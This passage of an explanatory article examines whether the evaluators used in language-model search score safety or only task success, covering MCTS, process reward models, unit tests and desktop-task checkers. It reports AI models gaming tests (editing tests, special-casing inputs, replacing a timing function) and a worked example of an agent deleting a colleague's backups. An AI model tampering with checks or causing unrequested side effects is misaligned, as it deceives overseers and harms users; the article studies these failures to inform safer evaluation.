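# Do the evaluators in language-model reasoning search score safety or only task success?

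## How does a language model search over reasoning steps, and what does the evaluator decide?

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and on a hard problem a single run often goes wrong early and never recovers. Search addresses this without changing the model's weights. The system has the model write several possible next steps or whole answers, scores each one, and uses its remaining computation on those with the best scores. Engineers use search methods for mathematics, programming and tasks on a computer. Researchers class them as "test-time scaling", which means using more computation when answering instead of during training. The scores determine which answer reaches the user, so it matters what they measure.

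The proposer is the language model that writes the candidate steps. The evaluator scores them, and it can be a trained model, an ordinary program, or a second language model working from a prompt. A branch is one line of steps in the tree of possibilities, and its value estimate is the number the search assigns to it, whether the branch is partial or finished. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts many of these systems into one notation and defines the value of a partial solution solely as its "potential to reach a correct final answer". A designer could add other criteria, such as safety, but evaluators in this literature predict task success by default.

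### Three search procedures

The simplest procedure is best-of-N: sample N complete candidates and return the one with the highest score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most prevalent way to select an answer using a model's scores. The evaluator is used only once, after the candidates are complete. If it scores individual steps, someone has to choose how to combine the scores, and the usual options (take the last score, take the lowest, or multiply them) can pick different winners from the same set. Another method uses no evaluator and instead samples many answers and returns the most frequent one.

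Beam search scores candidates before they are complete. At each step the proposer writes several continuations, the evaluator scores them, and the search keeps a fixed number, such as the best four, and drops the rest. With a beam of one, this is greedy search. The search never returns to a dropped branch, so a poor score at step two can eliminate a branch that would have led to a good result. Beam search also needs an evaluator that can score incomplete candidates, which many checks cannot do.

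Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go, can return to a branch it has explored little. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method's uses outside games, divides it into four phases that repeat until the computational budget runs out.

1. Selection: start at the root and walk down the tree, choosing a child at each node, until the walk reaches a node with nothing below it.
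2. Expansion: add new children there. In language-model search the proposer writes them.
3. Evaluation: estimate the value of each new child, either with a model that scores the partial branch or by letting the proposer run on to a finished answer and scoring that.
4. Backpropagation: carry the new number up the path and update the running value of every node on the way.

The selection phase needs a rule for choosing among children, and the standard one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

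$$\mathrm{UCT}_a = \bar{v}_a + c\,\sqrt{\ln n \,/\, n_a}$$

The search computes this number for every step $a$ available at the current node, which is the reasoning so far, and takes the step with the highest one. $\bar{v}_a$ is the average of the values the evaluator has given so far after the search took step $a$. $n$ is the number of visits to the node, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has taken step $a$ from it, and $c$ is a constant that the designer sets. The square root is a bonus for steps the search has rarely taken. It shrinks as the search takes a step more often and grows slowly while the search takes other steps. Raising $c$ makes the search try rarely taken steps more often, rather than repeat those that have scored well.

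*Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search (2020)* states that, under UCT, the probability of choosing a suboptimal step at the root falls towards zero at a polynomial rate as the number of simulations grows. "Suboptimal" here is defined by the evaluator's reward, so if that reward omits something, UCT is guaranteed only to converge on the best step by an incomplete measure. Language-model systems are in any case far from this limit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, list typical budgets of 16 to 128 simulations for mathematics and 20 to 50 for agents.

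Many systems use a variant that multiplies the exploration bonus by the probability the proposer assigns to the step, so the search explores steps with low probability less. The proposer's training therefore has a small influence on which steps are selected, as well as on which are proposed. This influence fades as visits accumulate and selection depends mostly on the average value.

### One small tree, from proposal to choice

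Suppose an agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, has to free 20 gigabytes on a shared server. The proposer writes three possible first steps: compress old log files, delete a colleague's backup directory, or list the largest files and ask their owners. The evaluator is task-only, so it scores each step by how likely the server is to have 20 gigabytes free at the end. Say it gives 0.55 to compressing the logs, 0.80 to deleting the backups and 0.40 to asking the owners.

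Best-of-3, applied to three finished plans with these scores, would return the deletion at once. A beam of two would keep the deletion and the compression and permanently drop the question to the owners. Monte Carlo tree search keeps searching. Each branch has one visit, so $n$ is 3, and with $c = 1$ each gets the same bonus of about 1.05. The deletion has the highest total, so the search expands it. The proposer writes a follow-up step, the evaluator gives it 0.90, and the branch's average rises to 0.85. In the second round, the deletion's bonus is smaller because its branch now has two visits, and the compression has a slightly higher total. The search expands the compression, and the new step scores 0.65, which brings that branch's average to 0.60. In the third round, the deletion has the highest total again, and its next step scores 0.95.

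| Branch | UCT, round 1 | UCT, round 2 | UCT, round 3 | Visits at the end | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Delete colleague's backups | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Ask the owners | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the budget ends there, the search returns the deletion, which has both the most visits and the best average. Implementations often choose by visits. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a high average may come from very few tries, while a high visit count implies with some confidence that the average is good.

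The evaluator supplied six of the numbers in this tree, and everything else in the arithmetic is a visit count. None of the six scores takes into account who owned the backups. Exploration gave the harmless compression a second visit, but a second visit only produces another forecast of free disk space. If the evaluator had lowered the deletion's score to 0.10 because of the damage, compression would have led from the first round, with 1.60 against 1.45 for asking and 1.15 for deleting.

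In the example, the steps are still unexecuted text, as in most language-model planning. An agent that tried out its branches on the live server would have destroyed the backups before making a final choice.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a reasoning chain, given the problem and the steps before it. The score represents either the correctness of the step or the chance that the chain will end in a correct answer, depending on the training labels.

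An outcome verifier checks the finished result, for example by comparing it with a known answer, running a unit test (a small program that runs the candidate code and compares its output with the expected output), or testing the end state of a computer task. It can only check complete candidates, and it usually returns pass or fail.

A reward model gives a whole response a single score, and it is trained on pairs of responses that people or AI systems have ranked. Training usually maximises $\log \sigma(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-))$, where $R(\tau^+)$ is the score of the preferred response, $R(\tau^-)$ is the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because this objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, only differences between scores are meaningful.

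A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to rate one candidate or compare several. It applies the criteria in the prompt and any others it learned in training.

Real systems mix these. AlphaLLM, one of the systems covered in Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey, computes a node's value as a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process score and an outcome score. A safety term could be added to this sum without changing the search, but all three existing terms concern the task. According to the survey, tree search helps most where a reliable check on the final answer exists, with gains of 10 to 40% over single-pass decoding typical in mathematics and programming. The field developed around problems with answer keys, so its evaluators measure correctness.

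### Three meanings of "safety"

People who ask whether an evaluator scores safety may be asking about any of three kinds of failure. The first is harmful content or help with a harmful request, such as a convincing fraud letter for a user who wants to defraud pensioners. The second is harmful side effects, where the agent does the legitimate job it was given but damages something else along the way, as with the backups. The third is reaching the goal by illegitimate means. On the same server, for example, an agent could edit the script that reports free space so that it prints a larger number.

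OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on risks and tests released with its flagship model, covers these failures separately. One part gives figures for how safely the model handles disallowed requests. Another covers destructive or unauthorized actions in browsers and workplaces, such as data loss and unauthorized transactions. A third covers "oversight gaming", where a model reasons about how its work will be graded and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The categories overlap somewhat, since OpenAI files "circumvention of controls" with the destructive actions though it could also count as illegitimate means, but the distinction is useful because a task-only score relates differently to each failure.

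When a request is harmful, task success and harm rise together, so the most persuasive fraud letter gets the highest score and does the most harm. When the harm is a side effect, the score doesn't measure it, and harm may rise or fall with the score depending on whether the destructive route is the easier one. When a candidate uses illegitimate means, it tampers with what the evaluator measures, so a higher score may be evidence that something is wrong.

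### Three ways a score can carry safety

Safety can enter an evaluator through its instructions or training labels. Liu and colleagues list safety among the criteria that a rubric (a written list of standards for a judge or reward model) may contain, along with correctness, usefulness and conciseness. According to their inventory of training data, the reward model ArmoRM learned in part from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with human judgments of harmfulness. The best-known dataset for process reward models (PRMs), PRM800K, instead consists of solutions to mathematics problems with human marks on each step. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric missing an important requirement gives misleading scores, even when the accompanying critique is fluent.

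Values inherited from the base model can also bring safety into the scores. Developers commonly build a reward model or PRM by replacing an existing language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. If that language model had already gone through safety training, some of its dispositions may survive in the scores even though nobody labelled the training data for them. A judge is a more obvious candidate for this inheritance, since it usually gets no further training.

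An evaluator that scores only task success can still favor safe candidates by accident. On a server where ordinary users cannot delete each other's files, the plan to remove the backups would fail, so the evaluator would mark it down. If the agent had administrator rights, the deletion would work and the plan would no longer lose points for failing. A test of whether an evaluator scores safety therefore needs cases in which the unsafe candidate is more successful at the task, to see whether the evaluator still ranks it lower.

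### What developers disclose about deployed search

Several commercial products run something like parallel search, but their makers describe it in only a sentence or two. On its *o3-pro* model page, OpenAI says the model "uses more compute to think harder". When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI described the "pro" version as the ordinary thinking model in a setting that used parallel computation at test time. For the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes pro mode as applying more model work to a request before returning a single final answer, and tells developers they need not ask for several candidate answers. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI adds that pro mode "aggregates the model work", but this refers to billing users for all the tokens spent on the way to the answer, not to merging candidates. These descriptions leave open whether there are separate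 candidates and what chooses among them.

OpenAI also offers a multi-agent feature, in which one instance of the model runs several subagents in parallel and combines their results. The feature mainly divides up the work, and the model itself does any choosing.

Google has described how Deep Think generates answers but not how it chooses among them. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and may revise or combine them "before arriving at the best answer". Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes the newer version's results to parallel reasoning over multiple hypotheses. The "best" answer could be chosen by majority vote, a trained reward model, a judge with a rubric, or the model's own reading of its drafts. These methods have very different implications for safety.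 If the model that wrote the drafts also chooses among them, its safety training can influence the choice as well as the drafting. That second influence may be absent if a correctness model ranks the drafts.

The safety measures that OpenAI does describe are not part of any score. In the same guidance for GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model generates its output and can block it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all tool-using work for misaligned behaviour. These checks can stop a bad answer, but they do not change which of the remaining candidates ranks highest.

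Safety testing can also miss the selection step. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5 pro in the parallel setting because it considered the results for the ordinary thinking model strong proxies. That may well have been right, but only if whatever picked the final answer did not favour the unsafe candidates among those the model proposed.

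## What do process reward models learn to score?

A process reward model (PRM) learns its scores from labels on individual steps, so whether it scores safety depends first on how those labels are made. Developers have mostly either paid people to judge each step or had a program estimate how often a step leads to the known answer.

### Labels written by people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the human-labelled dataset PRM800K. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions whose answers a program can check. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions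 and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path.

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and unfinished work, it trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so nobody labelled the steps after it. OpenAI also favoured showing them solutions that its current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, yet 73% of the steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this imbalance as one reason PRMs often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong.

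In the common version with two labels, training a PRM minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $r_i$ is the probability the model gives that the step is good. The labeller's standards enter only through $y_i$. If a labeller gives 0 to one step for bad arithmetic and 0 to another for being reckless, training pushes both scores down in the same way.

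Lightman and colleagues had the PRM choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and it chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It beat a model trained only on final answers, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew. OpenAI built the PRM from a GPT-4 model trained only to predict text, with no training on human preferences. The PRM therefore cannot have inherited a chat model's refusal habits, though it may have learned some sense of right and wrong from the text.

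### Labels computed from the answer

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to do without them. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they take a solution up to step $i$, have a language model (the "completer") finish it $N$ times, and compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

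$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*) \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't, so the soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. Suppose the known answer is 42. The eight continuations from a sound step end in 42, 42, 40, 42, 17, 42, 42 and 40. Five match, so the soft label is 5/8, or 0.625, and the hard label is 1. The continuations from a step with an error end in 40, 40, 36, 42, 40, 40, 38 and 40. Only one matches, because it happened to correct the error, so the soft label is 1/8, or 0.125, but the hard label is still 1.

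A bad step is more likely to get a hard label of 1 as $N$ rises. If each continuation from the step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the probability of a hard label of 1 is $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%, when $N$ is 4, and about 57% when $N$ is 8. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they checked 160 steps by hand. With their largest completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at $N = 4$, and agreement fell as they added continuations. They still trained their PRM on hard labels, because these fit a standard training pipeline and soft labels gave no clear improvement.

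An automatic label also depends on the completer. A weak completer may fail to finish a solution from a good step, and the step is then wrongly labeled as bad. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels.

Lightman's labels mostly record whether a step is correct, and Wang's record its contribution to a right answer, but some definitions mix the two. The annotators for the baselines in *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant error", meaning a step that either contains wrong reasoning or makes the correct solution unreachable unless it is revised. They marked that step and every later one as incorrect.

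### One score for a whole chain

To rank finished solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one treats the steps as independent. Wang and colleagues take the lowest score. *FreePRM* (2025) uses the score of the last step, which makes some sense because the model has read the whole solution by then. In this example each rule picks a different chain:

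| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 six times | 0.53 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 | **0.77** | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.60 | **0.99** |

Lightman and colleagues found that the method of combining step scores made little difference. They tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as good or as bad, and the four results ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%. These results are for mathematics, where the evaluator's standard for a bad step matches the goal's.

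The rule for combining step scores could matter more for safety. Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. A careful plan is often longer, because it includes a step to check a permission or ask someone. Four steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.81, and six steps at 0.95 to 0.74, so the extra care lowers the total even when the PRM scores every step highly. The minimum has no such bias, and one very low step score is enough to give the whole chain a low score. Under the last-step rule, a problem detected at an early step counts only if it still lowers the final score.

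Tree search raises the same issue when it passes values up the tree. According to Wei and colleagues, systems typically average the values for mathematics, take the maximum for code, and take the minimum for document retrieval. If a PRM did lower a step's score for being harmful, averaging would partly offset the penalty as higher-scoring continuations accumulated beneath that step.

### What a step label cannot express

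Suppose a problem asks for the fastest route for a pharmacy van that leaves for a clinic at eight. School Lane takes 12 minutes and the ring road takes 17. A by-law bars vans from School Lane before nine. The proposer can read the by-law, but whoever wrote the answer key used only the map and gave 12 minutes as the answer.

One solution contains the step "take School Lane". Seven of its eight continuations reach the reference answer of 12 minutes and one makes an addition error, so the step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. Another solution contains the step "vans may not use School Lane at this hour, so take the ring road". All eight continuations give 17 minutes, so both labels are 0. A PRM trained on many problems like this would learn to give low scores to steps that mention the by-law, which is worse than giving the by-law no weight.

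The result is milder if the task has a goal instead of an answer key. If the parcel only has to arrive by 8:30, both routes succeed in all eight continuations and get the same label. These labels don't train the PRM to prefer either route, so the search might pick the illegal or the legal one depending on what else differs between them.

A human labeller working from OpenAI's instructions would have more discretion. She can see that the key gives 12, which pushes her towards approving School Lane. But a step also has to be "reasonable" and appropriate in context, so if she knows the by-law she could mark the step negative. The instructions don't mention harm or rules, so this would depend on the labeller, and solutions to MATH problems would seldom give her a reason to consider either.

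Correctness and harmlessness overlap. A misplaced decimal point in a medicine dose is both wrong and dangerous, and a good correctness label catches it. If the by-law were part of the problem and the answer key respected it, breaking it would be a wrong answer. But correctness labels miss harm that comes from doing the task well, because such a step is correct and gets a 1. A wrong but harmless step, such as adding a minute too many to the ring road's travel time, gets a 0.

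### The claim that process supervision is safer

OpenAI saw an advantage for alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) in rewarding steps. Its announcement of the PRM800K work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents the method as training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it also rewards any bad reasoning that happens to get there. A person who checks every step can withhold the reward from bad reasoning, and what remains should be easier to read. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" for these reasons. They argued that the alignment tax, the performance often lost by using a safer method, was negative here because the PRM also solved more problems, but cautioned that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

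The part of the argument about bad reasoning is well supported. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training looked for mistakes in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on the hardest of the four problem sets, which is at Olympiad level. On hard problems, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was correct.

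The claim about safety has much less support. The person who shared OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, commented that the experiments concern capabilities and bear on safety only by analogy. That seems right, because the labellers only judged whether steps were correct, reasonable and useful for solving a mathematics problem.

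Automatic labels weaken the claim further, because no person endorses the steps. OpenAI objected to outcome supervision because it uses outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour. Wang and colleagues applied the same proxy to individual steps, labelling a step good if the answers that follow from it are right. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists six works that label steps this way. This method also gives a step full credit when its continuations reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which is common on hard problems according to the ProcessBench figures.

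It is less clear whether this trade hurts performance. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K at choosing correct MATH solutions. They attributed this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 when the solutions being scored came from other models. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on a different task, locating the first mistake in a solution. A PRM they trained on PRM800K did this better than the publicly available PRMs they tested, including Math-Shepherd and two others built by roughly the same method. The base models differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of labels. Still, it makes sense that labels recording a step's contribution to the final answer would help more with choosing solutions, and that labels recording a step's correctness would help more with finding mistakes. A developer who only wants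 right answers has a reason to use the cheaper automatic labels, which lack the human endorsement that OpenAI's safety argument relied on.

### PRMs outside mathematics

Since 2025 researchers have built PRMs for tasks where harm is easier to imagine than in algebra, but the labels still concern correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several domains, defines a good step as correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. "Appropriate" here means only that the step fits logically with the steps before it, so it doesn't cover safety.

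*BioPRM* (2026) checks biology laboratory protocols step by step and sorts errors by whether they involve the action, object, parameter or state. Catching a parameter error, such as a wrong temperature, may well prevent an accident. But the scheme has no error type for hazard, so a flawless protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen would receive a 1 at every step.

Some developers replace human judgement with a program or another language model. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites each step as a separate logical inference and checks it with Z3, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. These labels are precise, but they don't measure what the inference is for. *PRO-Step* (2026), a PRM for systems that look up documents before answering, uses the language model QwQ-32B as its labeller. The team relabelled 50 runs by hand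 and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. A stronger model then separately audited the labels. Its agreement with QwQ-32B had a kappa of 0.82 on answer steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, which were labelled by whether a thought added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit. Harm is also a matter of judgement, so labelling for it might produce similar disagreement.

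The problem is plainest with agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, so developers of PRMs for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. This applies Math-Shepherd's method to actions with side effects. In the disk-space example, outcome-based labels would favour deleting a colleague's backups, because that frees the space in almost every continuation, while a message to the owners may go unanswered. The same paper proposes replacing learned step scores with checks that a program derives from the declared inputs and outputs of each operation. These checks are harder to exploit than a PRM, but a well-formed command to delete the wrong directory would pass them.

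### What the benchmarks test

ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The evaluator must identify the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, along with missing conditions or justifications. At least three experts had to agree on the location, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree. The PRMs available in 2024 did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each solution, and they generalised poorly to harder problems.

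*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors more finely. The team took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert specific kinds of errors, producing 6,216 cases in nine categories, including redundancy, circular logic, contradiction between steps and missing premises. The "deception resistance" category covers statements altered so subtly that they still look correct, and is not a safety test despite its name. People scored 83.8 overall, the best PRM 68.2 and a Math-Shepherd model 47.0. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) groups its cases by reasoning pattern.

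Neither PRMBench's nine categories nor ProcessBench's error types cover harm or rule-breaking. A brief literature search found no experiment reporting how a correctness-trained PRM scores harmful or rule-breaking steps, though one may exist. PRMs trained on safety labels don't show how a correctness-trained PRM would score these steps, because safety labels record harm directly.

The missing result could be a low score or a high one. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models generalise poorly when the domain or format of the reasoning changes, and a harmful plan differs greatly from a MATH solution. PRMBench's method would suit the experiment well. A language model could rewrite a correct step so that it still reaches the answer but breaks a rule, and any drop in the PRM's score would measure how much the rule affects scoring.

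## What do unit tests and other task checkers leave unmeasured?

Unlike a PRM, an outcome verifier checks the finished result directly. It passes every result that meets all the conditions its writers included, and it gives those results the same value however much they differ in other ways.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model writes a website calculator that receives arithmetic as text and returns the answer. In most programming languages, the easiest solution is to pass the text to a function that runs any text as program code. A longer solution first rejects anything except numbers and arithmetic signs. Both programs return 5 for "2+3" and pass a test suite that contains only arithmetic, so the suite doesn't detect that a visitor can send the first program a command and the server will run it.

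A search that uses this suite as its evaluator must break the tie some other way, for example by returning the first or shortest program that passed. Choosing the shortest would tend to favour the dangerous one. Vero and colleagues found that resisting their attacks made a working calculator 15.1% longer, and working programs 5.9% longer on average across all tasks.

### Working code and secure code

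BaxBench has 392 tasks, each asking a model to write one of 28 server programs, such as a message board or an image converter, in one of 14 programming frameworks. It runs functional tests to check that each program does its job, and attacks the finished code to check that it is secure. BaxBench tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. For each model, around half of the programs that passed the functional tests were vulnerable to at least one attack. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%, but three other models had a higher share of programs that were both working and secure. The best of these, o3-mini, reached 35%.

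Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, made a similar comparison inside large existing projects, with a benchmark called SusVibes. They found security holes that developers had repaired in open-source Python projects. For each one, they took the version just before the repair and removed the feature that contained the hole. The agent is then asked to write the feature, without being told about the hole. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness.

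The team kept a task only if the original faulty code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. So at least one program with a security hole is known to pass each of the 186 functional test suites, even though these suites contain 67 tests on average, compared with 3.5 in the security suites.

Zhao and colleagues ran four models in three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. These are the results for one framework, SWE-agent:

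| Model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 | 12.9 | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 6.5 | 65% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the same share of each model's working solutions was insecure. These shares probably overstate the risk in ordinary code, because both benchmarks were built from tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, and a human developer had already made a mistake on every SusVibes task.

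Functional tests can miss security holes that don't change a function's output. One such hole appeared when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version skipped the dummy check and returned immediately. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker could measure the response times and work out which usernames exist.

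Newer models do better on BaxBench. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the leading closed models of October 2026 wrote working and secure programs 56% to 59% of the time, and open-weight frontier models 40% to 52%. Across thirteen models, BaxBench scores had a 0.97 correlation with scores on an ordinary coding benchmark. On SusVibes, however, every frontier model's pass rate was still 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. The correlation means that a better coding model tends to write safer code, but a search chooses among candidates from one model, and functional tests don't distinguish a secure program from an insecure one that works equally well.

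Developers can instead ask the proposer for secure code. Vero and colleagues found that a general reminder to follow security best practice helped the reasoning models considerably but the other models only a little. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that such a reminder also helped substantially when agents wrote a server program from scratch. In existing C and C++ projects, though, every agent it tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

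The gains on SusVibes were small. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell slightly. When they had the model identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share that both worked and were secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Some solutions that had been both working and secure stopped working. A search that used only the functional tests would discard those failures, but it could not tell which of the remaining solutions were secure.

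### Passing the tests by illegitimate means

Insecure code usually still does what the user asked, but a program can also pass the tests without doing so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models write such programs, using short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected value, so a test might require a prime-checking function to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a second one that required a different result for the same input.

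The agent's instructions were to follow the written task, stop and report any flawed tests, and not modify them. An agent that obeyed would fail the tests, so every pass involved cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

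The models used four methods to pass the tests. They edited the tests, or wrote code that returned the expected value when it recognized the exact test input. They also returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or counted calls to the function so that it could give different answers to the same question. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting tasks.

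A search that scores candidates with these altered tests fails every honest solution and passes every cheating one. These rates are not estimates of everyday cheating, because real test suites seldom contradict the task outright and a model has less reason to cheat when an honest solution can pass. But models also cheat outside this benchmark. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models such as o3 had replaced a program's timing function to manipulate the scoring.

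How often agents cheated depended heavily on the test setup and instructions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still use the other three methods. Letting agents give up and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest.

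Hiding the tests is easier in a search than in ordinary agent work, because the evaluator can run tests that the proposer never reads. Reporting each failure to the proposer weakens this protection, since the reports reveal what output the tests require. Even when the tests were visible, letting agents submit several times with feedback on failed tests raised the average pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

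A second evaluator could look for cheating. When Zhong and colleagues prompted language models to detect it, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects.

### Checking the end state of a computer task

OSWorld is a benchmark with 368 public tasks in which an agent controls the desktop of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset. The tasks use applications such as spreadsheets, email and an image editor. Each task has its own checker, which tests at the end whether the agent carried out the instruction.

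*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong et al., 2026) uses these checkers to build training data. At each step, the system samples several next actions from the agent, groups those that look like the same behaviour, and explores the largest groups. Each additional branch gets its own virtual machine, which repeats the earlier actions and then tries something different. The OSWorld checker scores every finished branch 1 or 0. The system discards the branches that score 0 and trains the agent to imitate the rest, giving extra weight to tasks the agent rarely solves. This raised the share of 300 OSWorld tasks that the agent solved in at least one of eight attempts from 22.7% to 30.3%.

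Suppose an agent is told to save a spreadsheet as report.csv, and a dialog asks what to do with an unsaved letter in another window. One branch saves the letter and another discards it. If the checker only compares the contents of report.csv with the expected contents, both branches score 1 and the agent learns to imitate both. The grouping step could make this worse. If most of the sampled actions discard the letter, the search may drop the branch that saves it before the checker scores anything. Once the agent has trained on a branch that discards the letter, that side effect becomes part of the proposer's behaviour, with or without the search.

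The same project indicates how much can happen on a desktop without affecting the score. To test whether agents cope with interruptions, Zhou and colleagues wrote 153 small programs, many of which imitate another person using the computer by writing notes, running commands or browsing folders. The programs avoid any files that the task's checker refers to, and the original checkers run unmodified. An agent that did unwanted things outside those files would get the same score as one that didn't.

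Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained agents on other benchmarks, including a refusal test in OSWorld-G, a companion benchmark for locating items on a screen. The agent's score fell from 14.8% to 1.9% after training on branches from ordinary desktops. The agent trained on branches from desktops with interruptions scored 16.7%, although the same kind of checker had selected its data. The drop is therefore probably not due to the checker alone, even though it passes only completed tasks and so never rewards stopping. The refusal test is also part of a set of visual-reasoning benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about how an agent treats harmful requests.

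The paper lists unintended actions and unauthorised control of software among the risks of stronger agents. It recommends that future work add permission limits, auditing and human oversight.

### Harm done while the search explores

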